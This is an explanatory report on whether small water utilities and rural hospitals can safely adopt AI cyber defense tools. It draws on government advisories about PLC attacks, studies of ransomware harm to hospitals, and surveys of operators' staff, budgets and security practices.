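# Can Under-Resourced Critical Infrastructure Operators Safely Adopt AI Cyber Defense Tools?

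## Who are these operators, and what are they being offered?

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot do without for long, such as drinking water, electricity and hospital care. Large companies run some of these services, but town water departments, rural hospitals and local power companies run many of the others, often with one computer specialist or none. An under-resourced operator runs an essential service with little or no dedicated security staff and a small security budget.

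Governments and security firms now offer these operators AI defense tools, which use machine learning or a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) to find, sort, explain or respond to security threats. Much of this software is free. In August 2026 the US government launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives Texas water utilities security and AI tools from thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, a firm that specializes in industrial equipment. Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, reported that the pilot opened while at least twelve states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks on water systems, and that its lessons will inform a possible expansion to other states. In October the consulting company Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, announced a program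 for up to 500 water, electric and gas utilities with under $100 million in annual revenue. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, put the three organizations' spending at $10 million, or $20,000 per utility if all 500 places fill. By late November a new group was also helping water utilities in 26 states, according to Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*.

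Someone still has to install a free tool, read its reports and decide how to respond. It is hard to say whether an operator with one technician can do all that safely.

### Two example operators

One hypothetical operator is a water utility that serves 6,000 people. It pays one outside contractor to look after its computers, and at night one person runs the plant alone. That person knows pumps, tanks and chlorine levels but has no training in judging whether a login is suspicious. Another hypothetical operator is a rural hospital with three IT staff, who keep the patient records, email, telephones and scanners working. None of them works on security full time.

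Real utilities closely resemble the invented one. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, an account of a pilot that gave utilities free security training, quotes participants who described themselves as "the only employee" and mentions others who relied entirely on outside IT vendors. One utility in the pilot, the East Rio Hondo Water Supply Corporation in southern Texas, has about 9,300 customers. The person in charge of its cybersecurity had no previous training in the subject.

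The number of such utilities depends on which systems are counted. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn about Capacity Development* gives about 156,000 public water systems in the United States, more than 97% of which serve 10,000 or fewer people. That total is often cited in arguments about water security, but it is a little misleading because a public water system needs only 25 users or 15 connections, so schools, restaurants and campgrounds with their own supply are included. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) gives a newer, lower total of nearly 144,000, of which roughly 49,500 are "community" systems that supply the same homes all year. Fewer than 10% of these community systems serve 10,000 people or more, but they reach 84% of customers. The other 16%, about 52 million people, are served by some 45,000 small utilities. Most water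 systems are not connected to one another, so an attack on one would usually affect only one town.

The hypothetical utility, with 6,000 customers, falls between two thresholds in federal law. Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA that they have done both. Smaller systems are exempt. But a federal grant program that covers cybersecurity is only for systems that serve at least 10,000 people.

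Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, understaff security and are slow to install fixes. "Leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, spend heavily on defense and can change quickly. They argue that skilled attackers are scarce and have left many weak targets alone, which allowed the owners of those targets to spend little on security. AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, so targets that were once not worth attacking become worth it. Murphy and Stone are writing about companies in general. A company may choose to risk spending little, but a town utility may never have had the money to spend more.

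The other label, "low-maturity critical actors", also dates from 2025 and comes from work on differential access, the proposal that AI developers should shape who gets advanced security capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. Maturity covers an organization's own security and its ability to adopt new tools, and criticality is how much others depend on it. Under the proposal, critical but immature organizations would be among the first to get access and would receive extra support. The label fits the water sector better than any single small utility, because criticality rises with the number of people served, and a utility with 6,000 customers is critical mainly to them.

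### From a way in to damage

Both example operators run office IT, the ordinary computers that handle billing, email and records. The water utility also runs operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. In OT, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) often controls a machine or process directly. A PLC might read the water level in a tank and switch a pump on or off according to a short program, while a worker watches the readings on a display.

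Utilities used to keep operational technology (OT) separate from the office network and the internet. Hinchman (2026) explained the change in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to Congress from its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office. Remote connections help utilities control pumps and pipes spread over a large area, but they also let online attackers reach the equipment.

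An attack on the hospital would probably go through office IT and end in ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization out of its own systems or data until it pays. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has described how criminals using the Medusa ransomware typically work. They get in by phishing (messages that trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), by buying access from a broker, or through a newly disclosed flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. Then they move from machine to machine, often with the same remote-access programs that IT staff use, collecting passwords and copying data out. They encrypt the victim's data last and threaten to publish what they took, so defenders have a chance to catch them at each earlier step.

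The water utility could suffer the same thing, and it is also open to a more direct attack. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, describes attackers who used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect directly to PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. They copied the controllers' programs, altered them and falsified data on the operators' displays. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. In the worst case, the night operator would see normal readings while the equipment ran outside its safe limits. According to CISA (2026), some of the ways in are cellular modems that an operator, vendor or installer fitted and may never have documented. An attack of this kind need not involve an office computer, so a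 tool that monitors only the office network could miss it even when working correctly.

Security software sends automatic alerts when it detects something suspicious on the systems it monitors, such as a login at 3 a.m. or a program that starts rewriting hundreds of files. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real attacks, which need a person to review them, and which are harmless, like a 3 a.m. login by a contractor working late.

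### What the tools may do

Small operators can most usefully sort AI defense tools by what the tools are allowed to do, because that determines how much work is left for people and how much damage a mistake can cause.

Some tools only give advice. The Dragos software in the October program lists the devices on a utility's network and ways to deal with their weaknesses. Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant, summarizes alerts and answers questions about them. A person still has to read the advice, judge whether it suits the plant and make the change. At the water utility that person is the contractor, who would have thirty more jobs if the software listed thirty weak devices.

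Other tools sort alerts and close the ones they classify as harmless. Microsoft has an agent that does this with emails that employees report as phishing, and the security company CrowdStrike has one for alerts from the computers it monitors. These tools are AI defense agents, meaning that they investigate by themselves and can take actions. Such an agent could spare the hospital's three IT staff a lot of tedious work, but they would still have to handle the cases it passes on to them. They would also have to recheck a sample of the alerts it closes, because otherwise nobody would look at those again.

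Tools that find and patch flaws are mostly used by the companies that write software, rather than by operators. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that human reviewers had missed. The bug was fixed before the faulty version was released. Google's CodeMender also writes the fix, which a person then reviews. A hospital benefits only when someone there installs the update, and Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Patching OT is harder because, as Hinchman told Congress, much of the equipment is too old to work with modern security measures. Patching would also have done little for the exposed PLCs in the FBI's advisory, whose internet connection was the first thing to fix.

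The broadest permission an organization can give a tool is to contain an attack without asking first, for example by isolating a machine, disabling an account or blocking traffic. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption and Darktrace's autonomous response can both do this before anyone has read the alert, which appeals to a hospital with no IT staff on duty at 2 a.m. People still have to decide beforehand which machines the tool must never touch, then check what it did and reverse any mistakes. If it isolates the computer that the night operator uses to control the pumps, the operator has to work out that a security tool cut the connection, rather than a cable fault, and know whom to call. The organization can limit this risk at the start by running the tool in observe-only mode, where it reports what it would do but changes nothing.

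An operator does not have to run any of this itself. In managed detection and response (MDR), an outside firm watches an operator's systems around the clock and responds to attacks, increasingly with its own AI tools. The firm does much of the daily work, though the operator still has to agree on what the firm may switch off. Sabin lists the companies in the Texas pilot but not what their tools may do on a utility's network, which a utility manager would want to ask about before accepting.

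### Two kinds of error

Whatever its permissions, a tool can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm about something harmless. Its recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks.

Suppose the hospital's systems produce 1,000 alerts in a month, and 10 of them come from real attacks. The tool flags 20 alerts, of which 8 are real, so it misses 2 attacks and raises 12 false alarms. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A vendor could also truthfully say that the tool classified 986 of the 1,000 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 98.6%. But a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects attacks when attacks are rare.

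The harm from these errors depends on what the tool is permitted to do. If it only advises, staff lose some hours to the 12 false alarms. If it can contain attacks without approval, the false alarms could lead it to disconnect 12 computers in a working hospital. The 2 missed attacks are dangerous either way, but more so if the tool has closed them, because they are then among 980 alerts that everyone believes are harmless.

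### What "safely" has to mean

An operator adopts a tool safely if it can do four things, and doing one well does not make up for doing another badly.

The operator has to install the tool properly. The tool needs data from every part of the network that matters, and someone has to set its permissions to suit the particular plant or hospital. Even a careful installer can easily miss an undocumented modem, which leaves a gap. Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association who writes about AI for water utilities in general, adds that many small water systems lack the sensors and control systems that would supply an AI tool with good data.

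The utility also has to supervise the tool by having a particular person check its work often enough to catch mistakes. People tend to check less when a tool does well, and checking less than its error rate warrants is called automation complacency. Because one contractor handles all the utility's computer problems, the checking may not happen even without complacency.

Operators also need to know how far to trust the tool, which is hard to learn from experience. A utility that suffers one serious attack in ten years sees too few to learn what share its tool catches. It can run planted tests, which are harmless simulated attacks, to see whether the tool and the staff catch them, or it can rely on the vendor's figures. Pham notes that utilities without AI expertise come to depend on vendors, and that models can be "black boxes" whose outputs operators struggle to interpret. An operator that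 cannot judge the tool may develop automation bias, following its recommendation against contrary evidence or doing nothing because it raised no alert.

The last requirement is to cope when the tool fails, whether it misses an attack, cuts off the wrong machine or stops working. That takes manual fallback, the ability to run the service by hand or on paper while the digital systems are down. Hinchman recounted that when hackers with ties to Iran got into a Pennsylvania water system in 2023, workers halted pumping at one station and ran the system manually. A small plant with no security staff might do rather well here, so long as the people on shift still know how to open the valves by hand.

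## How much harm do attacks on small operators do?

An AI defense tool can prevent at most the harm that attacks would do without it, so the size of that harm limits what the tool can be worth to an operator. The best measurements come from hospitals, because Medicare, the US government insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, records each hospital stay it pays for. Water utilities have no similar records, so the evidence about attacks on them comes mostly from government counts and news reports.

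### What ransomware does to a hospital

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to Medicare payment records. They identified the attacks from a security company's data, the breach reports that hospitals must file with the government, and news coverage. In a longer working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 374 attacks on healthcare providers, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals.

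Attacked hospitals tend to be larger and more urban than others, so a direct comparison would confuse the effect of the attack with the effects of size and location. The researchers instead followed each attacked hospital week by week, from five weeks before the attack to about five weeks after it, and subtracted the change over the same weeks at other hospitals in the state. They left out hospitals in the same referral region, the area whose patients normally go to the same major hospitals, because those hospitals might have taken in patients the attacked hospital turned away. As a check, they repeated the calculation with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group. Both versions assume that the date of an attack is close to random. The researchers tested this and found that nothing they measured about a hospital, including its patient numbers and death rate, predicted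 when in the year the attack came.

In the first week of an attack on a hospital, emergency visits, inpatient admissions and outpatient visits fell by 17% to 25%, and all three recovered within two to three weeks. Medicare revenue fell further, by 19% to 41%, probably because hospitals could also do less for the patients who still came. Outpatient revenue from imaging, such as X-rays and CT scans, dropped by 44%, and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. The estimated loss for an average hospital is about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of a year's revenue, before investigation and legal costs.

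Deaths are harder to measure. A hospital under attack sends some patients elsewhere, so the people it admits that week may be more or less sick than usual. The researchers therefore looked mainly at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. But patients still in bed on a given day are usually sicker than those who have gone home, so this group would have a high death rate even without an attack. To correct for this, the researchers took the difference in death rates between these patients and people whose stays began in the preceding five weeks and ended before the attack, then subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack. The remainder is the extra risk of death from being in an attacked hospital.

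About 3.7% of patients in the sample died in the hospital. An attack added 1.27 percentage points to that rate, or roughly 13 more deaths per 1,000 patients, a relative increase of 34%. When the comparison group was hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%. The table gives both estimates with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the appendix by Neprash and colleagues.

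| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients, all attacks | Extra deaths per 100 patients, without the two largest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, no attack | 1.27 (0.4 to 2.1) | 1.15 (0.0 to 2.3) |
| Attacked at least five weeks later | 1.40 (0.5 to 2.3) | 1.26 (0.1 to 2.4) |

The two largest attacks hit hospital chains and account for a good part of the data. Excluding them lowers the estimates only slightly but makes them less certain, and the interval just reaches zero when the comparison group is hospitals in the same state. So attacks very probably raise deaths among these patients, but the increase could be a third of the headline figure or well above the headline figure.

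The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers chose the hospitals. In the working paper, the estimate with same-state hospitals as the comparison was only 0.77 points. It rose after the researchers matched the comparison hospitals more closely and dropped some of the attacked ones. The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in the hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving it, or the extra deaths may be too few to show up in that broader count. The data cover only people in traditional Medicare, so they exclude nearly all younger patients.

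Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of 59 studies, cite Neprash's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. That is about one extra death for every two of the roughly 150 hospitals attacked. Straw and colleagues explain that nobody has combined the studies into a single figure because 40 of them are qualitative accounts of what happened at a particular hospital, and the rest measure things too different to average. The evidence on deaths across many attacks therefore comes mostly from one research group and one set of records.

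Some attacks do less damage. The WannaCry ransomware spread through more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but it lasted less than a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, and found no rise in deaths. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that harm grows with the length of the outage. If so, a tool that catches an attack a day earlier could be valuable even if it doesn't keep the attackers out.

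### Small and rural hospitals

Most of these results come from hospitals unlike the rural one with three IT staff. Of the 148 attacked hospitals in the published analysis, only about ten were Critical Access Hospitals, a federal category for very small and mostly rural hospitals. The share of Critical Access Hospitals was three times as high in the comparison group. The estimate of extra deaths therefore mainly reflects larger hospitals, and it is unclear how well it applies to small ones.

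*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) uses the same list of attacks and the same kind of week-by-week comparison, but separates rural and urban hospitals. In the first week, admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones, so inpatient care was disrupted about equally at both. Outpatient visits fell much more at rural hospitals than at urban ones (35.3% against 22.0%), while emergency visits fell less (10.0% against 19.3%).

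Emergency visits may have fallen less at rural hospitals because some patients had nowhere else to go, even when their hospital was working on paper. The nearest hospital that was not under attack was four to seven times farther away for rural patients than for urban ones, in both miles and travel time. The analysis covers patient numbers and revenue but not deaths, so it cannot show whether rural patients did worse. Some probably did, since a longer ambulance ride matters a lot in a stroke or a heart attack.

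Rural hospitals were also attacked less often. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay et al., 2023) compared the 163 victims with 4,368 other hospitals. Only 26.4% of the victims were rural, compared with 48.9% of the other hospitals, and the victims' average revenue was $361 million, compared with $222 million. These figures imply that attackers hit about 10 of roughly 1,340 Critical Access Hospitals in six years, or 0.7%, compared with nearly 5% of other hospitals.

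This goes against the common belief that ransomware mostly strikes the weakest. Victims and other hospitals also did not differ on measures of IT sophistication. But McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues could see only attacks that succeeded. Criminals may have targeted richer hospitals, or they may have tried everywhere and got further in large hospitals, which have more staff to fool and more machines to break into. In the first case, a small hospital is protected only as long as criminals keep preferring richer targets.

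### Harm to the neighbors

Some of the harm falls on hospitals that were not attacked. In May 2021 ransomware shut down the electronic records and imaging of a San Diego health system with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds, causing four weeks of disruption. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, counted patients at two nearby emergency departments during those four weeks, the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

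Daily visits to the two departments rose by 15%, from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The number of patients who left before a clinician saw them more than doubled, from 158 to 360. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the departments still scanned and treated stroke patients as quickly as before.

A before-and-after count like this has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in San Diego that spring would look like an effect of the attack. Visits were still at 239 a day in the month after systems came back, which suggests that part of the increase had another cause. The evidence that the attack affected ambulance numbers is stronger, because they rose sharply and then fell most of the way back.

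Doctors in San Diego also studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024). Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they arrived, survival with good brain function fell from 40.0% to 4.5% during the attack and then recovered. This often-quoted drop was from four patients out of ten before the attack to one out of 22 during it, so two more survivors would have tripled the second figure. The doctors also lacked full records of ambulance journey times, so they could not tell whether diversion caused the deaths.

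Larger studies support the finding that attacks crowd nearby hospitals, but not that they increase deaths there. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined disruptive attacks on California hospitals from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits fell temporarily at the attacked hospitals, while emergency visits and admissions rose at nearby ones. Neprash and colleagues also found that neighboring hospitals took in most of the patients an attacked hospital lost, but they found no significant rise in deaths among patients at those neighbors in almost two million admissions. A small group of emergency patients could still have done badly without noticeably changing the average across so many admissions, so this result doesn't quite contradict the earlier finding on deaths.

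An attack on a rural hospital will probably not overwhelm a city's emergency rooms, because the hospital has fewer patients to send to its neighbors. But those neighbors may be an hour's drive away. In San Diego, neighboring hospitals limited the damage, and some of them were less than a mile away.

### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

In late July 2026, water utilities in several states found that outsiders had reached the controllers that run their equipment. Lyngaas (2026) reported on July 31, in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, that some utilities had told residents to boil their water, switched to manual operation and taken systems offline. In late August, CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July.

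Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in many cases the utility's PLC was connected directly to a cellular modem. Anyone who finds such a modem's address can connect to it unless someone has restricted access.

Once connected, the attackers changed passwords and reassigned the controllers' network addresses, as TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes. Changing a password locks out the utility's staff. Changing an address has much the same effect, because the plant's display software still tries to connect to the old one. The pump may keep running, but staff can no longer monitor or control it.

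In some towns the attackers also affected water pressure, and officials issued precautionary boil-water advisories. Pressure normally keeps dirty groundwater from seeping in through cracks in the pipes, so a utility that loses pressure has to assume contamination until tests rule it out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, judged that the attacks caused only limited disruption.

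Utilities coped by returning to manual operation, which a small plant can do for a while. Someone has to go to each station, read the gauges and work the pumps by hand. At the hypothetical utility serving 6,000 people, the night operator works alone and cannot be at the treatment plant and a pump station across town at the same time. Working this way for a weekend is tiring, and doing so for a month would take more staff than the utility has.

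If all 100 systems were community water systems, they would be about one in 500 of the country's roughly 49,500. But the count includes wastewater systems and covers only the cases that CISA knew about. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) makes clear that the count is of systems attackers targeted, only some of which were disrupted. The risk is much higher than one in 500 for a utility that has a controller open to the internet, but it is impossible to say how much higher because nobody has published the number of such utilities.

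The government had also not formally said who was responsible when CISA published its count. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, and the FBI's July advisory had already attributed similar attacks on PLCs to groups affiliated with Iran. Sabin also relayed a report in the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant at about the same time and caused a four-day shutdown, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial equipment, told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind both, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed.

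### The August warning about AI-written attack tools

On August 19, 2026, the NSA, with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), which describes attacks on a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers look for controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, then use AI and public information to write programs that get in through known flaws or unchanged default passwords. These programs pass for ordinary monitoring software and can both read and change a controller's settings.

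The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing to cause disruption later. They named no group. They were alarmed mainly because AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working attack tools for industrial equipment.

The advisory only partly supports this claim. The agencies did not say how they knew that AI had written the programs or how many controllers the attackers had reached. They also did not say that the July attackers had used such programs, although the two campaigns' targets overlap. Attackers clearly now use AI for this work, but the advisory does not show how much difference AI has made.

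The disguise is a particular problem for small operators. A utility may have several legitimate programs that read its controllers, some installed by a contractor who has since left, so a new one might not stand out. The agencies warned that owners who rely on outside firms for remote access may not realize that their controllers are exposed.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial equipment, said in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that this kind of exploration is the first half of an attack and that the second half takes little effort. He has a commercial interest in such warnings, but his point follows from how controllers work, since an attacker who has studied a plant's settings already knows which ones to change. The worst outcome he described was a physical process running in a state that nobody in the control room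 can see.

### Is a small operator still too small to bother with?

The argument of Murphy and Stone, that cheaper attacks make neglected targets worth hitting, starts from a simple model of what an attacker gains. An attack is worth launching when

*chance of success × value of success > cost of the attack.*

Suppose a criminal thinks an attack on a small hospital has a one in twenty chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. The attempt is worth $2,500 on average. If it takes a skilled person a week, at a cost of $5,000, the criminal would lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the hospital's money and defenses haven't changed.

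Murphy and Stone add that attackers face more limits in practice. Until recently, an attack needed human judgment at many steps, and well-paid legal software jobs drew away many people with the right skills. Fear of arrest deterred others. AI most directly relaxes the limit on labor, because it lets one person attempt many more attacks.

They do not expect defenders' use of AI to make up for this at organizations that spend very little. They draw on Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's analysis of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of spending, the extra money tends to help the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels, it helps the defender, who can eventually find nearly all of them. A utility with one part-time contractor is at the low end. However, this argument is about searching for flaws in software, which a water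 utility doesn't do.

The hospital figures help explain why spending is so low. About 3.6% of hospitals suffered an attack in six years, or roughly 0.6% a year. If an attack costs a hospital $1.5 million, its expected loss is about $9,000 a year, which would hardly pay for a security product, let alone someone to run it. The real figure is higher, because recovery costs money and attacks have become more common. But the hospital's accounts omit most of what makes an attack serious, including extra deaths among its patients and crowded waiting rooms at neighboring hospitals, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will spend too little.

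From 2016 to 2021, attackers hit larger and richer hospitals far more often, which fits the idea that small size used to protect hospitals. The July water attacks fit it less well. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers used old weaknesses, such as controllers left open to the internet, and a utility could have prevented that by disconnecting the controllers. Experts told Sabin that AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers get in. Small water systems were already easy to attack, as the 2023 break-in at the Pennsylvania utility had shown.

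The attackers' goal was probably different as well. An attacker working for a government does not need a ransom, so it hardly matters that a town utility has no money. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that even small disruptions to infrastructure can have very visible consequences. In Murphy and Stone's terms, success was valuable and the cost was already low, so the attack was worthwhile without AI. The events in July are therefore good evidence that a small utility cannot count on being overlooked, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

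How much harm later attacks could do also depends on why the disruption was limited. The attackers may not have known enough about the equipment to do worse. Mueller said that attackers once might have had to obtain a controller or pore over its manuals before they could target it successfully, and AI speeds up that work. If lack of knowledge was the limit, a later campaign could be much more harmful. The attackers may instead have mainly wanted attention, in which case better tools might not change the damage much. Or the operators may have kept the disruption small by noticing quickly and taking over by hand. That defense also works against AI-written tools, but only if the staff notice the attack, and the FBI has described attackers who falsify the readings on operators' displays.

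Newer data could test the model's prediction about ransomware. If cheaper attacks are removing the protection of being small, small hospitals should make up a growing share of victims since 2021, when the published data end. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) announced in July 2026 that Neprash would lead a study of attacks on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Until newer data appear, a small hospital has a reasonable estimate of how badly an attack would disrupt it, but only an outdated estimate of how likely an attack is.

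## What staff, money and skill do small operators have?

A defense tool helps an operator only if someone there has the time and skill to run it. Several surveys give a rough idea of how many small operators have such a person. The results are probably too optimistic, because answering is usually voluntary and overworked technicians are unlikely to respond.

### Who does the work

In most rural water systems, a single operator treats the water, does the driving, reads the meters and answers the phone, according to *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (Tisdale, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May. Some of these operators have a part-time helper, and they have no IT department. Tisdale, who used to work on cybersecurity at the White House and now runs a policy consultancy, also cited outside figures that 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years and that rural cybersecurity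 jobs take about 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs. She was asking for more federal help, so she had reason to choose the bleakest numbers. Mischa Beckett of General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a government contractor, gave a similar account in StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds*, saying that smaller water facilities may have only four or five employees, and perhaps none who knows IT.

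A 2025 survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), a trade group, suggests a milder problem. Only a quarter of small systems reported limited ability to put security controls in place, according to AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds*. But survey results depend on who answers. *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report* (Water Finance & Management, 2026) says that the association's next survey, run in September and October 2025, drew 2,171 water professionals, about two-thirds of them experienced staff at systems with more than 10,000 connections. A system that size typically serves 25,000 people or more, several times as many as the hypothetical utility with 6,000 customers.

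Evidence on small hospitals comes mainly from interviews. A task group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that advises the US government, spoke to 42 executives of "resource-constrained" providers in 31 states, TechTarget reported. The council's *On the Edge* (2025) describes small and rural providers as "only marginally prepared" for attacks. The executives' organizations lacked staff, expertise and money and had old systems, according to 24x7's *Resource-Constrained Healthcare Providers Face Rising Cybersecurity Threats, Report Warns*. Interviews like these are useful for identifying problems but poor for measuring how common they are. The "resource-constrained" group also includes family clinics and nursing homes as well as hospitals.

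According to HIT Consultant, the council also reported that only 14% of healthcare organizations consider their IT security teams fully staffed. This second-hand figure covers organizations of every size. If it is roughly right, a rural hospital hiring a security specialist is competing with large hospitals that can pay more.

### What the UK survey adds

The best sample comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology and interior ministries. The polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Because Ipsos chose whom to approach, the results depend less on who volunteered to answer. The survey leaves out public bodies other than schools, so it would not cover a town water department or a public hospital. Businesses of similar size have to stand in for them. A utility with a dozen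 employees would count as small (10 to 49 employees), and a rural hospital with 200 as medium (50 to 249).

| Security measure | All businesses | Medium | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an outside security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Requires two-factor login somewhere | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Has a policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Has a list of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
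| Trained staff on security in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Has a continuity plan that covers cyberattacks | 33% | 73% | 85% |
| Reviews security risks from direct suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

The first column mostly reflects businesses with fewer than ten employees, since they make up the great majority. Larger organizations do better on nearly every measure. The exception is outsourcing, as 64% of small businesses have an outside security provider, compared with 42% of large ones, which can afford their own specialists.

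Only 22% of small businesses, and 12% of those with fewer than ten employees, review the risks that their direct suppliers pose. For many small operators, adopting an AI defense tool will mean that their outside IT provider installs one, and the operator may not ask what the tool is allowed to do.

Ipsos asked for the person most responsible for cybersecurity at each business and also recorded their job. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of these people had an IT job. In small businesses, the most common title was office manager (26%). Across all businesses, more than a fifth of respondents did not know whether they had insurance against cyberattacks. An office manager can learn to use a security product but may not be able to tell whether it has made a mistake.

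Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. It would stop many of the break-ins that start with a stolen password. Among the smallest businesses, the share that requires it rose from 35% to 43% in one year. Over the same year, the share of small businesses that assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan for cyberattacks fell from 53% to 44%. A plausible reason is that someone can switch on two-factor login in an afternoon, and some software providers now require it, while a risk assessment takes days of work and goes out of date. This suggests that small operators could manage AI tools that need little upkeep but would struggle with those that need regular care.

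The share with a two-week update policy has barely changed, from 32% in the earlier survey round that Murphy and Stone cite to 34% in the latest. These figures measure having a policy, which is easier than following one. Patching is hard in plants partly because the equipment is old. Beckett mentioned equipment that has been running for 25 or 30 years, and a British manufacturer told the interviewers that its machines depend on old software that would not meet the government's basic security standard. EPA's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025), from a task force that the agency led with the water industry, lists the same problem and adds that many small utilities cannot afford to replace old equipment.

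### Knowing what is on the network

An operator can connect a tool only to the devices it knows it has. The most useful figures for US water utilities come from a voluntary survey sent out in April 2021 by the Water Sector Coordinating Council (2021), which is made up of the national water associations and related bodies. It got 606 replies. *Cybersecurity* (2021), from WaterISAC, the sector's center for sharing security information, reports that only 38% had identified all the IT devices on their networks and only 31% all their networked OT.

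Even those percentages may be too high, because a utility that has forgotten about a cellular modem will believe its list is complete. Some utilities will have caught up in the years since, though. WaterISAC hosted an updated survey, *Water and Wastewater System Cybersecurity Anonymous Survey* (2025), which closed in December 2025. Its instructions asked for a reply from a staff member responsible for cybersecurity, so utilities with no such person may well have skipped it.

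A tool could fix some of this weakness. Software such as Dragos's can build the device list, which is tedious to make by hand and easy to get wrong. Someone still has to check which unfamiliar entries are legitimate, such as an old modem at a well, and which should not be there. At a small utility, the people who could do this are the night operator, who knows the well, and the contractor, who can recognize a modem on a network list.

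### Money

Security products usually have a minimum price, regardless of customer size. A $12,000-a-year product costs $2 per person for a utility serving 6,000 people and 12 cents per person for one serving 100,000. Tisdale cites an estimate that security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities as in large ones. Asked about security budgets, a small British health and social care business told the Ipsos interviewers "we can't just say okay well here's 18 grand" for new computers.

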